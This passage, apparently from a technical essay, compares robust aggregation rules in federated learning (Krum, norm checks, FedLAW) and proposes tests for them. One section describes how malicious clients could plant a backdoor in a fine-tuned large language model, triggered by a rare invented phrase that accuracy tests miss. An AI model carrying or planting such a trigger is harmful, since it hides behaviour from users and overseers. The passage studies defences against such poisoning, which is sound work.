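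Krum can reduce accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 without attackers, with data spread unevenly among 1,000 clients. The norm check and the trimmed mean both matched plain averaging at 86.6%, and Multi-Krum reached 86.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, because it discards all but one update. A designer who accepts the assumption of passive servers in order to run Krum could therefore get a much less accurate model than with a norm check.

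Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* that most robust aggregation rules remove suspicious clients and give the rest equal weight, so the model learns a class badly if the removed clients held most of its examples. Their method, FedLAW, learns the weights during training instead. The server tries out an update, asks the clients for their errors and gradients on the resulting model, and adjusts the weights. In an example with very uneven data and 40% malicious clients, the malicious clients' weights stayed low while the honest clients' settled at useful levels.

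FedLAW would be hard to combine with hidden updates, because the server needs every client's gradient and error and must contact the clients twice per round. It also lowers the weight of clients that report large errors, so it could disadvantage honest clients whose data are hard to learn. A limit on each client's weight reduces this risk by forcing the server to spread weight among more clients.

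### What a decisive test would need

These comparisons cover image classifiers, shopping records, movement data and news recommendations. None involves fine-tuning a large language model, where there are reasons to expect different results. An attacker can easily invent a phrase that honest clients never use, and such a rare input is an ideal trigger for a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor if the model behaves normally until it sees the phrase. Fine-tuning often changes only a small part of the model, and it is unclear whether this makes harmful updates easier or harder to spot.

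To test whether complex rules justify relying on a passive server, researchers should compare a norm check set at 1.5 times the median length with Multi-Krum, FLTrust and EnCAgg. They should use the versions of these rules that can run on hidden updates, including any compression, and let attackers optimise against each one separately. The attackers should try both to reduce accuracy and plant backdoors on rare inputs.

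One set of tests should select clients at random from at least 100,000, with 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30% of them malicious. Another should use ten organisations that take part in every round, with one or three of them malicious. Both should include a large language model and run for thousands of rounds. Researchers should report the final accuracy rather than the highest accuracy reached, the accuracy for honest clients with unusual data, and how often the backdoor works, both during the attack and long after it ends.

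If the norm check does about as well as the other rules with up to 1% malicious clients, large phone systems have no good reason to give up protection against a malicious server to use a more complex rule. If, in the ten-organisation test, another rule blocks backdoors that the norm check misses and does not exclude honest members with unusual data, hospitals and banks might reasonably accept the assumption that the server is passive in order to use that rule.
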